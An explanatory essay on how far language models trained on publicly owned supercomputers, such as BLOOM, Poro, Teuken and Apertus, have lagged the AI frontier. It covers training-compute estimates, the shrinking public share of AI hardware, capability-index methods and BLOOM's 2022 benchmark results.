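# How close models trained on public supercomputers have come to the AI frontier

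## What counts as a model trained on public compute?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Private companies build the most capable ones, and the best models publicly known at a given date are called the frontier. Since 2022, teams at universities and research institutes, sometimes working with companies, have also trained language models on supercomputers that governments own and researchers share. BLOOM was trained on a French machine in 2022, and Poro, Teuken and Apertus were later trained on machines in Finland, Germany and Switzerland, respectively. Judging how close any of them came to the frontier is mostly a matter of comparing numbers, but it first requires deciding which models to include, because "public" can refer to the machine, the money or the team, and a model is often public in one of these senses but not another.

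### How a language model is made

*Training LLMs on HPC Systems* (Penke, John and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a system that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the most probable next one. The model generates text by adding each predicted token to the sequence and predicting again. It contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually come next in real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions.

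Training a model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and nearly all of it runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips first designed for video games that suit AI because they do many calculations at once. A large training run spreads the model and its training text over hundreds or thousands of synchronized GPUs.

The longest stage is usually pretraining, which trains the model on a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (Ali, Fromm and colleagues, 2024) describes post-training the German-led model Teuken first on pairs of instructions and good responses, then on preferences between better and worse answers.

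Post-training of this kind takes far less compute than pretraining. *BLOOM* (2022) describes pretraining on 366 billion tokens and fine-tuning on 13 billion. Fine-tuning can still raise scores substantially. In *OLMo* (2024), a base model with 7 billion parameters scored 28.3 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which blind guessing earns 25 percent, and 47.3 percent after fine-tuning on instructions. A public base model is therefore not directly comparable to a company's finished assistant.

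### The rule for training compute

The usual measure of how big a training effort was is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into the model. A rule of thumb gives a good estimate of the pretraining part:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Two are the multiplication and addition each parameter takes part in when the model makes its guess, and about four more go into working out how that parameter should change afterwards. Some newer models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so only those active parameters go into the formula. The rule leaves out post-training, so it underestimates the total for models whose developers used a lot of compute at that stage.

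Parameter counts are a poor guide to how much compute a model's training took. Ali and colleagues trained Teuken, which has 7 billion parameters, on 6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 7 billion × 6 trillion, or about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. The same calculation gives about 3.9 × 10²³ for BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. BLOOM has about twenty-five times as many parameters as Teuken but took only about one and a half times the compute, because Teuken's training text was about sixteen times as long.

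Computing centres measure usage in GPU-hours (one GPU running for one hour), but operations are the safer unit for comparing projects. Ali and colleagues report using 812,321 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100, which can in theory perform 312 trillion operations a second at the precision that suits AI training. That many hours could have yielded about 9 × 10²³ operations, and the formula accounts for a little over a quarter of that. Some of the rest was lost to chips waiting for one another and to restarts after failures, and some may have gone on test runs. The number of operations in a GPU-hour also depends on the chip. Penke and colleagues report that in tests at Jülich, Nvidia's later GH200 delivered about twice the performance of the A100.

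### Who owns a public supercomputer, and who gets to use it

State-owned supercomputers are much older than language models. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, traces the first ones to American defence funding. National laboratories later used them for work such as climate modelling and nuclear weapons simulation. Most state-owned supercomputers are still general scientific instruments with many users.

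Public supercomputers can belong to national or international bodies. Jean Zay, where BLOOM was trained, belongs to GENCI, the French national agency for scientific computing, and a centre of the research council CNRS runs it. LUMI, in Finland, belongs to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a European body that pools publicly owned supercomputers across member states, according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A 2024 amendment to EuroHPC's rules added "AI Factories", which devote part of that capacity to AI training. The Finnish computing centre CSC hosts LUMI and awards time on it project by project, as it did for the text models in *Pretraining Finnish ModernBERTs* (2025).

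Academics can rarely train a large model without public compute. A 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) found that a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and that 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Teuken's GPU-hours would have taken 23 years on four A100s.

A public centre grants an allocation, a fixed amount of computing time. The Teuken team, for example, applied every year to a call for large projects from the Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, the German body that allocates time on the country's biggest machines. Reviewers judged the proposal against competing bids from other fields. A successful bid gave the team time on JUWELS Booster, a shared supercomputer in Jülich where jobs wait in a queue and the scheduling software stops each one after 24 hours. Penke and colleagues got round the limit with scripts that saved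 the model's state and submitted the next job automatically. The number of GPUs also varied, from 32 to 1,024 of the machine's 3,744.

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) contrasts commercial AI clusters, which have uniform hardware and a single purpose, with centres that must serve many sciences at once, like the Swiss one that runs Alps. Alps has 10,752 GH200 chips, according to *Apertus* (2025). Software divides the machine into separate platforms for weather forecasting, traditional simulation and machine learning, and staff move hardware between them by hand. During the training of Apertus, which used up to 4,096 chips, they temporarily enlarged the machine-learning share to meet release deadlines. A public centre can therefore give a large share of its capacity to one project, but it has to take that capacity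 from other users.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s at the end of 2025. The chips in Alps are of the same generation as the H100, so that is roughly 160 times the compute of the whole Swiss machine. This somewhat overstates OpenAI's advantage, because its chips are spread across many sites and about half of its compute in 2025 went to serving users. Still, even a tenth of the total would be sixteen times Alps.

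### Four arrangements that look alike

The clearest case is a model that a team trains from scratch, under an allocation it has won, on hardware owned by a state, a university or an international body. BLOOM, Teuken, Apertus and Poro all meet this description. *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* (2024) reports that Poro's training used 128 nodes of LUMI. The team does not have to be from the public sector. A researcher at Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, co-authored the Teuken paper. OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, which got access to LUMI through a partnership with CSC and the chipmaker AMD.

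OLMo's developers trained the model both on LUMI and on a commercial cluster from MosaicML to check that their code worked equally well on AMD and Nvidia chips. The two runs gave nearly identical results, so the public hardware did not make the model worse, at least at that modest size.

A state-funded developer can instead rent commercial hardware. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained its Falcon models on up to 4,096 A100s in Amazon's cloud. Falcon is evidence about what a government's money can buy, but not about public supercomputers, since the institute never had to share a national research machine with other researchers.

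Governments also subsidise GPUs for companies. India's national AI programme, the IndiaAI mission, gives out vouchers for computing time at commercial providers. Davies and Vipra warn that such schemes may simply subsidise incumbents, but they count them as public compute, which they define loosely as any use of government funds to give particular groups access to computing. That definition suits their comparison of policies, but it is too broad for judging what public machines can do, because it includes privately owned hardware.

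Results are most likely to mislead when a public project takes a private company's open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, and trains it a little further, often on text in a national language. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts efforts to "develop or adapt" models in a single category, which makes up 32 percent of the government projects it tracks. But developing a model takes far more compute than adapting one. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. If a university trained that model on another 100 billion, it would supply less than one percent of the total training compute, and the finished model's test scores would mostly reflect Meta's training.

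A strict test is whether developers pretrained the model from scratch on a publicly owned machine. BLOOM, Poro, Teuken and Apertus pass, as does one of OLMo's two runs. Falcon fails because the government behind it rents its chips, but it is still a useful comparison. If Falcon gets much closer to the frontier than the models trained on governments' own shared machines, sharing machines may be part of what holds those models back. If not, a lack of money and people is a more likely explanation.

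EuroLLM and LLM-jp are harder to classify. A group of European universities and companies trained the model described in *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) from scratch, probably on MareNostrum 5, a EuroHPC machine in Barcelona. LLM-jp, a Japanese research consortium, seems to have trained its early models on a shared university platform and its largest on cloud hardware rented with government money.

| Model | Where its developers trained it | Who provides the hardware | Arrangement |
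|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Jean Zay, France | GENCI and CNRS | Publicly owned machine |
| Falcon | Amazon's cloud | Amazon | State-funded developer, rented hardware |
| Poro | LUMI, Finland | EuroHPC and CSC | Publicly owned machine |
| OLMo (2024) | LUMI, and a commercial cluster | EuroHPC and CSC; MosaicML | One run on each |
| Teuken | JUWELS Booster, Germany | Jülich Supercomputing Centre | Publicly owned machine |
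| EuroLLM | Probably MareNostrum 5, Spain | Probably EuroHPC | Probably publicly owned machine |
| Apertus | Alps, Switzerland | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | Publicly owned machine |
| LLM-jp | Probably several machines | Probably both public and commercial | Probably mixed |

### How much of the world's AI computing is public

The Top500 list, the standard ranking of supercomputers, is not much help here. Entry is voluntary, and many cloud companies do not take part. The list also ranks machines by their speed at high-precision arithmetic, while AI training uses lower-precision number formats that are much faster. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku score about the same on the Top500 test, but Eagle is nearly seven times faster in one of the formats used for AI.

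*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses an original dataset of about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. Each system has AI chips and, when it started operating, had at least one percent of the performance of the leading system at the time. Systems are grouped by owner, with companies in one category and governments and universities in another. A third, mixed category includes private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government.

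The public share of total performance fell from about 60 percent in 2019 to about 15 percent in 2025 (given as "below 20%" in the summary), while the private share doubled from 40 to 80 percent. The leading public machines still grew 1.9-fold a year, but the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of about eight, roughly matching the fall in the ratio of public to private performance.

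The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain. The true public share is probably even lower than in the dataset, because governments publicise their machines while companies often don't disclose theirs.

Public models fell behind before governments lost the biggest computers. In June 2023 companies were already training the leading language models, although the most powerful AI supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues had found was still Frontier, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The big government systems of those years existed mainly for scientific research, and nobody had set them aside for months of training a chatbot. Companies have since taken the lead in hardware too. By March 2025 the largest public system, El Capitan in California, had 22 percent of the performance of Colossus, the cluster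 of Elon Musk's company xAI. El Capitan cost about $600 million and Colossus an estimated $7 billion.

More recent figures exist for companies but not for governments. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. This estimate is based on chip sales instead of a list of known machines, so it does not continue the earlier series. It still implies that governments and universities owned less than 29 percent, because that remainder also includes the compute of Chinese technology companies, xAI and smaller cloud firms.

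## How can one tell how far a model is behind the frontier of its time?

Governments own a shrinking share of AI hardware, but that share doesn't show how good the models trained on government hardware were. A model's distance from the frontier is commonly measured in three ways: by comparing its training compute with that of frontier models, by comparing their scores on the same tests (benchmarks), and by counting the months since a frontier model first did as well. These measures can give very different answers for the same model.

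### Training compute

For the compute ratio, the public model's compute is easy to work out, because public teams usually publish the parameters and tokens that go into the six-times rule. Companies often publish neither, so the frontier model's compute is usually an estimate. Epoch AI counts the operations where it can. If it knows only the hardware, it multiplies the chips' top speed by the time they ran and by a utilization rate, typically 30 to 50 percent. If it knows almost nothing, it estimates the compute usually needed to reach the model's benchmark scores. Even its "confident" estimates may be off by a factor of three either way, and its "speculative" ones by a factor of 31.

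*Compute-intensive models*, a public copy of Epoch AI's database, puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, with a 90 percent range of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. A public model trained with 10²⁴ operations could therefore have used anywhere from 1/44 to about 1/8 of GPT-4's compute.

Estimating a model's training compute from its test scores is more accurate than one might expect. When Epoch AI tried it on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. But using such estimates to measure how far behind a model is can be circular. Epoch AI's figure of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from that model's test scores, so a compute gap calculated from it largely restates the gap in scores.

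Even an exact compute ratio doesn't show how well a developer used the compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eleventh of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1-405B five months earlier, but DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on Epoch AI's combined index. OpenAI's GPT-5 is far ahead of xAI's Grok 3, though it took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a seventh of the estimate for Grok 3. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains part of this. Pretraining once made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute and was a decent guide to capability, but developers now also rely on reasoning post-training, synthetic data and distillation (training one model on another's output).

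Public estimates of training compute may also have been systematically too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations, under a quarter of the estimate for Grok 3, which came out in early 2025. Anthropic had earlier denied, in a note that Willison (2025) posted, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a 10²⁶-operation model, and put its cost at a few tens of millions of dollars.

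If McCandlish is right, some published comparisons have exaggerated how much more compute the frontier needs. The word "most" allows for exceptions, though. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the LessWrong forum, that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute without contradicting the statement.

### Benchmark scores

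Scores measure the result of training, which is closer to what most people want to know, but the same gap in percentage points can mean different things on different tests. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, GPT-4 scored 92 percent in March 2023 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a small coding model from Alibaba, scored 91 percent in September 2024, according to Epoch AI's data. The Alibaba model is clearly weaker across all the tests each has taken, but GSM8K had become too easy to separate them. On OTIS Mock AIME, a much harder set of competition problems, GPT-4 scored 1 percent and GPT-5 scored 87 percent, so it is useless for ranking models weaker than GPT-4.

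Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing models and benchmarks on one numerical scale. Epoch AI built its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on their method. The formula at its centre predicts how model *m* will score on benchmark *b*:

performance(m, b) = σ(α_b [C_m − D_b])

C_m is the model's capability, which becomes its ECI score. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, so the bracket is the model's margin over the benchmark. The slope α_b sets how sharply scores rise with that margin. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the bracket is zero and the predicted score is 50 percent.

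Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2. For a model with a capability of 130, the slope times the difference between capability and difficulty is −2, which gives a predicted score of 12 percent. The predicted score is 50 percent for a model at 140, 88 percent at 150 and 98 percent at 160. The same ten-point gain in capability adds 38 percentage points between 140 and 150 but only 10 between 150 and 160, so raw percentages are a misleading measure of how far apart two models are.

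Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by collecting all the scores it can find and having a computer search for the values that fit them best. One version in late 2025 used 1,123 results from 147 models on 39 benchmarks. Two models can be compared without scores on the same benchmarks, as long as other models connect them. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may share no useful benchmark, but models from the years between have scores on both the easy benchmarks and the hard ones.

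The fit alone doesn't determine the scale, because the predictions would stay the same if one added ten to every capability and difficulty, or doubled them all and halved the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets two scores by hand, 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. As with degrees Celsius, only differences are meaningful, so a model at 140 isn't 40 percent better than one at 100. When the index came out in 2025, five points corresponded to about a doubling in the length of software task that a model could finish.

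A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI score, and Epoch AI prioritizes models that might be at the frontier. Of the public and state-funded models named so far, only the Falcon series appears in Epoch AI's September 2026 table. One has to compare BLOOM, Poro, Teuken, EuroLLM and Apertus with frontier models on individual benchmarks, using results obtained under similar conditions.

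The other widely used composite is the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It is simpler, an average over a set of tests that the company runs itself under one set of rules. This consistency makes it good for ranking models released around the same time. It is a poor guide to when models first reached an older level of capability, because the company occasionally replaces easy tests with harder ones, and a model's score can then fall even though the model hasn't changed.

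### Months of delay

Operations and index points mean little to most readers, so the most useful summary is often the capability lag, which is the time between the first frontier model to reach a given level and the later model that matched it. For example, Meta released Llama 3.1-405B on 23 July 2024, and its ECI score is 128.97. The first closed model (one whose parameters the developer keeps private) to reach that level was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June with a score of 130. GPT-4o had come very close in May, with 128.80. Llama's lag is therefore 33 days, or about one month.

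The one-month figure is very uncertain, and the real gap could plausibly be anything from a small lead to a delay of well over a year. To see how far chance could move a score, Epoch AI randomly resamples its benchmark results 500 times and refits the index each time. For Llama 3.1-405B, the middle 90 percent of the resulting scores run from 124.7 to 130.8. A closed model first reached the bottom of that range in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out with 126.2, which would make Llama 16 months late. No closed model reached the top of the range until OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview appeared on 12 September 2024, which would put Llama seven weeks ahead. The ends of the range are less likely than the middle, and this calculation treats the closed models' own scores as exact, which they aren't.

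The range is so wide mainly because the frontier was moving slowly. It rose by 2.6 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, so a small error in a model's score becomes a large error in its estimated lag. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gained about 6 points a year until September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The frontier has gained about 14 points a year since then, so a six-point gap that used to mean a lag of a year now means about five months. Lags measured after 2024 are therefore more precise, but a public model that stays the same number of months behind now trails by more than twice as many points.

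### What can distort the comparison

Comparing a base model with an assistant can distort the gap considerably. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), compared models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training, with their scores on the company's in-house version of the ECI. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had about the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5. Post-training can apparently add 10 to 15 points, around a year of frontier progress at the recent pace.

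A model's score also depends on the test settings. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.1 when it answered directly and 142.5 when it could first reason for up to 32,000 tokens.

Leaked test questions are harder to correct for. Most benchmarks and most training text are on the web, so a model may have seen the answers. Developers can also tune a model to do well on popular tests without improving it much otherwise. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models are behind closed ones. It is unclear whether this applies to public projects. Some of them are fully open, so outsiders can at least search the training text for test questions, which they can't do for GPT-5.

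An older model's lag may also be understated because the records start too late. The standard ECI leaves out everything from before 2023. Meta's Llama 2-70B, released in July 2023, scores 113.6, and the first closed model in the standard table to reach that level is GPT-4, released four months earlier. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* extends the index back to December 2021. In that version, GPT-3.5 passed the same level in March 2022 and Google's PaLM did so in April, which increases Llama 2-70B's lag to 16 months.

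The scores in those older rows are also uncertain. Epoch AI loosened its four-benchmark minimum to include some of them, and its *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* urges caution about any score from before 2023. For example, GPT-3.5 scores 118.6 in the extended index, while the GPT-3.5 Turbo of June 2023 scores only 113 in the standard one.

A model's score can differ between index versions even if its test results haven't changed, because every new result means refitting the index. In the late-2025 version, Llama 3.1-405B scored 128.07 and GPT-4o 128.38, so GPT-4o was the first to reach Llama's level and the lag is 71 days instead of 33. Anthropic's in-house index is even less stable. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, that index uses Epoch AI's method but adds the company's private benchmarks. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* reports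 that Anthropic cut the number of evaluations from 25 to 11 for one release, and all the earlier models' scores shifted slightly. Scores from different versions, or from Epoch AI's and Anthropic's indices, shouldn't be subtracted from one another.

Finally, companies have better models than the ones they have released, so a model's lag behind released models is a minimum. The charts in Kaplan's post include three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, that the company had not released by early December. 机器之心 describes the November one as a marked step up from Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. The lag behind unreleased models is longer by the number of months companies hold them back, which outsiders seldom learn.

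### The frontier at five dates

The table lists the frontier models at five dates when there is a public or state-funded model to compare with them. Where the most capable model is not the one trained with the most compute, the table lists both.

| Date | Model | Training compute (operations) | ECI, with 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | No score |
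| Mid-2022 | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI, March 2022) | Not known | 118.6 (104.3–122.2), extended index |
| Mid-2022 | PaLM (Google, April 2022, unreleased) | About 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 114.6 (98.9–118.8), extended index |
| September 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | About 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) |
| February 2024 | GPT-4, until Claude 3 Opus on 4 March | About 2.1 × 10²⁵; Opus about 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 126.2; Opus 126.5 (122.1–128.9) |
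| September 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | About 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 (fixed by definition) |
| September 2025 | Grok 3 (xAI, February 2025) | About 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 139.1 (136.4–140.3) |
| Late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, November 2026) | Not known | No figure yet; Fable 5, from June, has 162.5 (159.3–165.8) |

PaLM's training compute is estimated by multiplying its 540 billion parameters by its 780 billion training tokens, then by six. The estimate for Grok 3 is based on the 100,000 H100 chips in xAI's cluster and the company's own comparisons with its previous model. The estimate for Claude 3 Opus is derived from its benchmark scores, so it can't be used as an independent check on them.

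The compute gap depends heavily on which row is used for comparison. In September 2025, a public model trained with 10²⁵ operations would have been about 7 times behind GPT-5 and 46 times behind Grok 3 in compute, although GPT-5 was a much better model than Grok 3. The gap with GPT-5 better indicates how much compute good results required, while the gap with Grok 3 better indicates how much hardware a company could put behind a single model.

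There is little data for late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the ECI in November. Extending Epoch AI's trend line from June would put the frontier at about 168 by then. That may be too high, since no model released in July or August beat Fable 5.

### Why twelve months counts as near

A model is near-frontier if it at least matches the best model released at least twelve months before it. Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but estimates of lag are too imprecise for a six-month one. Refitting the index more than doubled Llama's lag, and the confidence interval for that lag spans a year and a half. A cut-off of twenty-four months is too generous because, at the current pace, it allows a gap of about 28 points, which is larger than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

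How much the choice matters depends on the date. These are the scores a model would have had to match:

| Release date | Six-month rule | Twelve-month rule | Twenty-four-month rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | 142.7 (o1) | 130.0 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 126.2 (GPT-4) |
| 5 December 2026 | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 153.1 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 136.6 (o1-mini) |

For a model released in September 2025, allowing a lag of two years behind the frontier instead of one would have lowered the required score by less than four points, because the frontier had barely moved between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Allowing only six months would have raised the required score by almost 13 points and ruled out nearly every model without reasoning training. But by December 2026, allowing two years instead of one would lower the required score by 16 points.

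Llama 3.1-405B passes all three rules at its central score. At the low end of its interval, it would pass only the twenty-four-month rule, because GPT-4 was still the best released model both six and twelve months before Llama 3.1-405B came out.

The threshold can also jump within days. A model released on 1 September 2025 had to match Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while one released two weeks later had to match o1-mini, which scored almost seven points higher. A public model within a few points of the threshold is therefore a borderline case, and we can conclude much only when a model passes or misses by a wide margin.

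## How close did BLOOM come in 2022?

BLOOM, released in July 2022, had 176 billion parameters. That made it about the same size as OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known private model of the time, which had 175 billion. But GPT-3 was already two years old, and companies had since learned how to get better performance from models of a given size.

### Who built it, and on what

The idea for BLOOM came from Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, according to the company's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*. Hugging Face launched the project, called BigScience, in 2021 with a grant of computing time from GENCI, the French agency that owns the Jean Zay supercomputer. *BLOOM* describes how a core of Hugging Face staff and French language researchers soon grew into an international collaboration. More than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered and organized themselves into 30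 working groups. Hundreds contributed directly to something the project released.

Far fewer people ran the training itself, and much of the engineering skill came from companies. Hugging Face assigned more than half a dozen full-time employees to the training and paid for all the infrastructure except computing time on Jean Zay, the public supercomputer. Microsoft engineers spent many weeks adapting their training software to the project's needs, and Nvidia engineers gave advice.

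GENCI and IDRIS, the CNRS centre that runs Jean Zay, supplied 384 A100 GPUs, with 32 more in reserve to replace the one or two that failed each week. Training started on 11 March 2022 and used 1,082,990 GPU-hours, or about 117 days on 384 chips. In a notice posted during the run, BigScience refers to "the 416 A100 GPUs" of Jean Zay, so the project apparently had every A100 in the machine. That was a large commitment for Jean Zay, which served more than 1,000 research projects according to GENCI's *Delivery of the largest "open science" multilingual language model ever produced* (2022).

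The final run produced only an estimated 37 percent of the carbon emissions from BigScience's work on Jean Zay. Trial runs and testing produced the rest. GENCI mentions 5 million hours of computation, which probably includes that earlier work.

### What the compute amounted to

BLOOM's training text covered 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. English made up about 30 percent of it and code about 11 percent. BLOOM trained on 366 billion tokens, which took about 3.9 × 10²³ operations by the six-times rule.

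Training BLOOM took about a quarter more computation than GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ floating-point operations, but only 15 percent of the roughly 2.5 × 10²⁴ that Google used for PaLM, which it announced in April 2022. At the speed BigScience achieved, the 384 GPUs that trained BLOOM would have needed just over two years to train PaLM.

BigScience used its GPUs about as well as anyone could have expected, but it had too few of them to match Google. In 1,082,990 GPU-hours the chips could in theory have performed 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and the useful work came to 32 percent of that. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports 32.5 percent for a model that Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI trained on 768 A100s in the same months. Teuken's developers later managed a little over a quarter.

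### Why GPT-3's size was no longer enough

BLOOM also had too many parameters and too little training text for its compute, although nobody at BigScience could have known this when they chose its size. In late March 2022, a few weeks into the training run, DeepMind published its Chinchilla study. The study found that, to make the best use of a fixed amount of compute, developers should scale model size and training text together, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about two for BLOOM.

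Under the six-times rule, training a model with N parameters on 20N tokens takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations. Setting that equal to BLOOM's 3.9 × 10²³ gives a model of about 57 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. So, according to the Chinchilla results, BigScience could have built a better model with the same compute by making it a third of the size and training it on three times as much text. Training all 176 billion parameters at the recommended ratio would have taken about 3.5 trillion tokens and nearly ten times the compute.

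The team could do little about the new results by then because its collection of text held only about 341 billion tokens. In response, it trained on another 25 billion tokens of repeated text, which lengthened the run by 7 percent.

But PaLM was even further from the recommended proportion, with 1.4 tokens per parameter, so the shortage of text doesn't explain why BLOOM was behind PaLM. GPT-3 had about 1.7. Models of that generation all had too many parameters for their training text, and Google made up for that with six and a half times BLOOM's compute.

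Meanwhile, OpenAI had improved its models in a way that parameter counts don't measure. It had instruction-tuned text-davinci-002, part of the GPT-3.5 series, which means it had trained the model further to do what users ask. Bommasani, Liang and Lee (2022), in *Language Models are Changing AI*, found that this kind of tuning allowed an Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters to compete with a Microsoft and Nvidia model ten times its size. They also noted that the companies had not published their tuning methods, so a public project couldn't simply copy them.

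### How well BLOOM did on tests

The best comparison comes from Stanford's HELM project. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, tested 30 models from 12 organizations on 16 core tasks in English, such as answering questions, summarizing news and recognizing toxic comments. They gave every model the same prompts, usually with five worked examples, and ran each test three times with different examples. They compared the models in pairs on each task, and a model's win rate is the share of its comparisons in which it was more accurate.

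BLOOM came tenth of the 28 models in the accuracy ranking:

| Rank | Model | Developer | Parameters | Instruction-tuned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | text-davinci-002 | OpenAI | Not disclosed | Yes |
| 2 | TNLG v2 | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | No |
| 3 | Anthropic-LM | Anthropic | 52 billion | Yes |
| 4 | OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | No |
| 7 | GPT-3 (davinci) | OpenAI | 175 billion | No |
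| 8 | GLM-130B | Tsinghua and Zhipu AI | 130 billion | Partly, during pretraining |
| 9 | OPT-66B | Meta | 66 billion | No |
| 10 | BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | No |

The win rate was above 90 percent for text-davinci-002 and above 55 percent for BLOOM. On many tasks the differences were modest, and the best open model, which varied by task, usually came within five points of the best model that wasn't open. But text-davinci-002 was far ahead on harder tasks. It solved 35 percent of the school maths problems in GSM8K, while no other model except OpenAI's specialized coding model solved more than 16 percent. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, it scored 62 percent and the runner-up scored 36 percent, so BLOOM scored 36 percent at most.

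BLOOM looks better on two of the other measures, ranking fifth for both robustness (accuracy when prompts contain disturbances such as typos) and fairness (accuracy when, for example, the wording changes to another dialect). GPT-3 ranked lower on both. I would not make much of a difference of two or three places in any of these rankings, though, because scores depend so much on the format of the prompts. OPT-175B scored 79 percent on a test of common sense when each possible answer had its own prompt and 30 percent when one prompt listed all the answers, as in a multiple-choice exam.

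BLOOM's rank also overstates how well it compared with the best models, because Liang and colleagues could not access PaLM or DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. PaLM was probably far ahead. Zeng and colleagues list scores of 37.8 for PaLM and 11.3 for GPT-3 on 24 difficult tasks for which each model saw one example.

Zeng and colleagues reported worse results for BLOOM than Stanford did. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, BLOOM scored about 32 percent, compared with 43.9 for GPT-3 and 44.8 for GLM-130B. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, BLOOM scored 64 percent and GPT-3 scored 76. Zeng and colleagues were promoting GLM-130B as a rival to BLOOM, and they ran MMLU on BLOOM with the prompts they used for their own model. But prompts alone are unlikely to explain a gap of about 12 points on both tests, and MMLU depends heavily on factual knowledge, which was also a weakness of open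 models in the Stanford tests.

*BLOOM* reports that the model solved 15.5 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, at the first attempt. GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, solved 15.4 percent. OpenAI's Codex, a 2021 model with only 12 billion parameters but extra training on code, solved 28.8 percent.

### OPT as a private control

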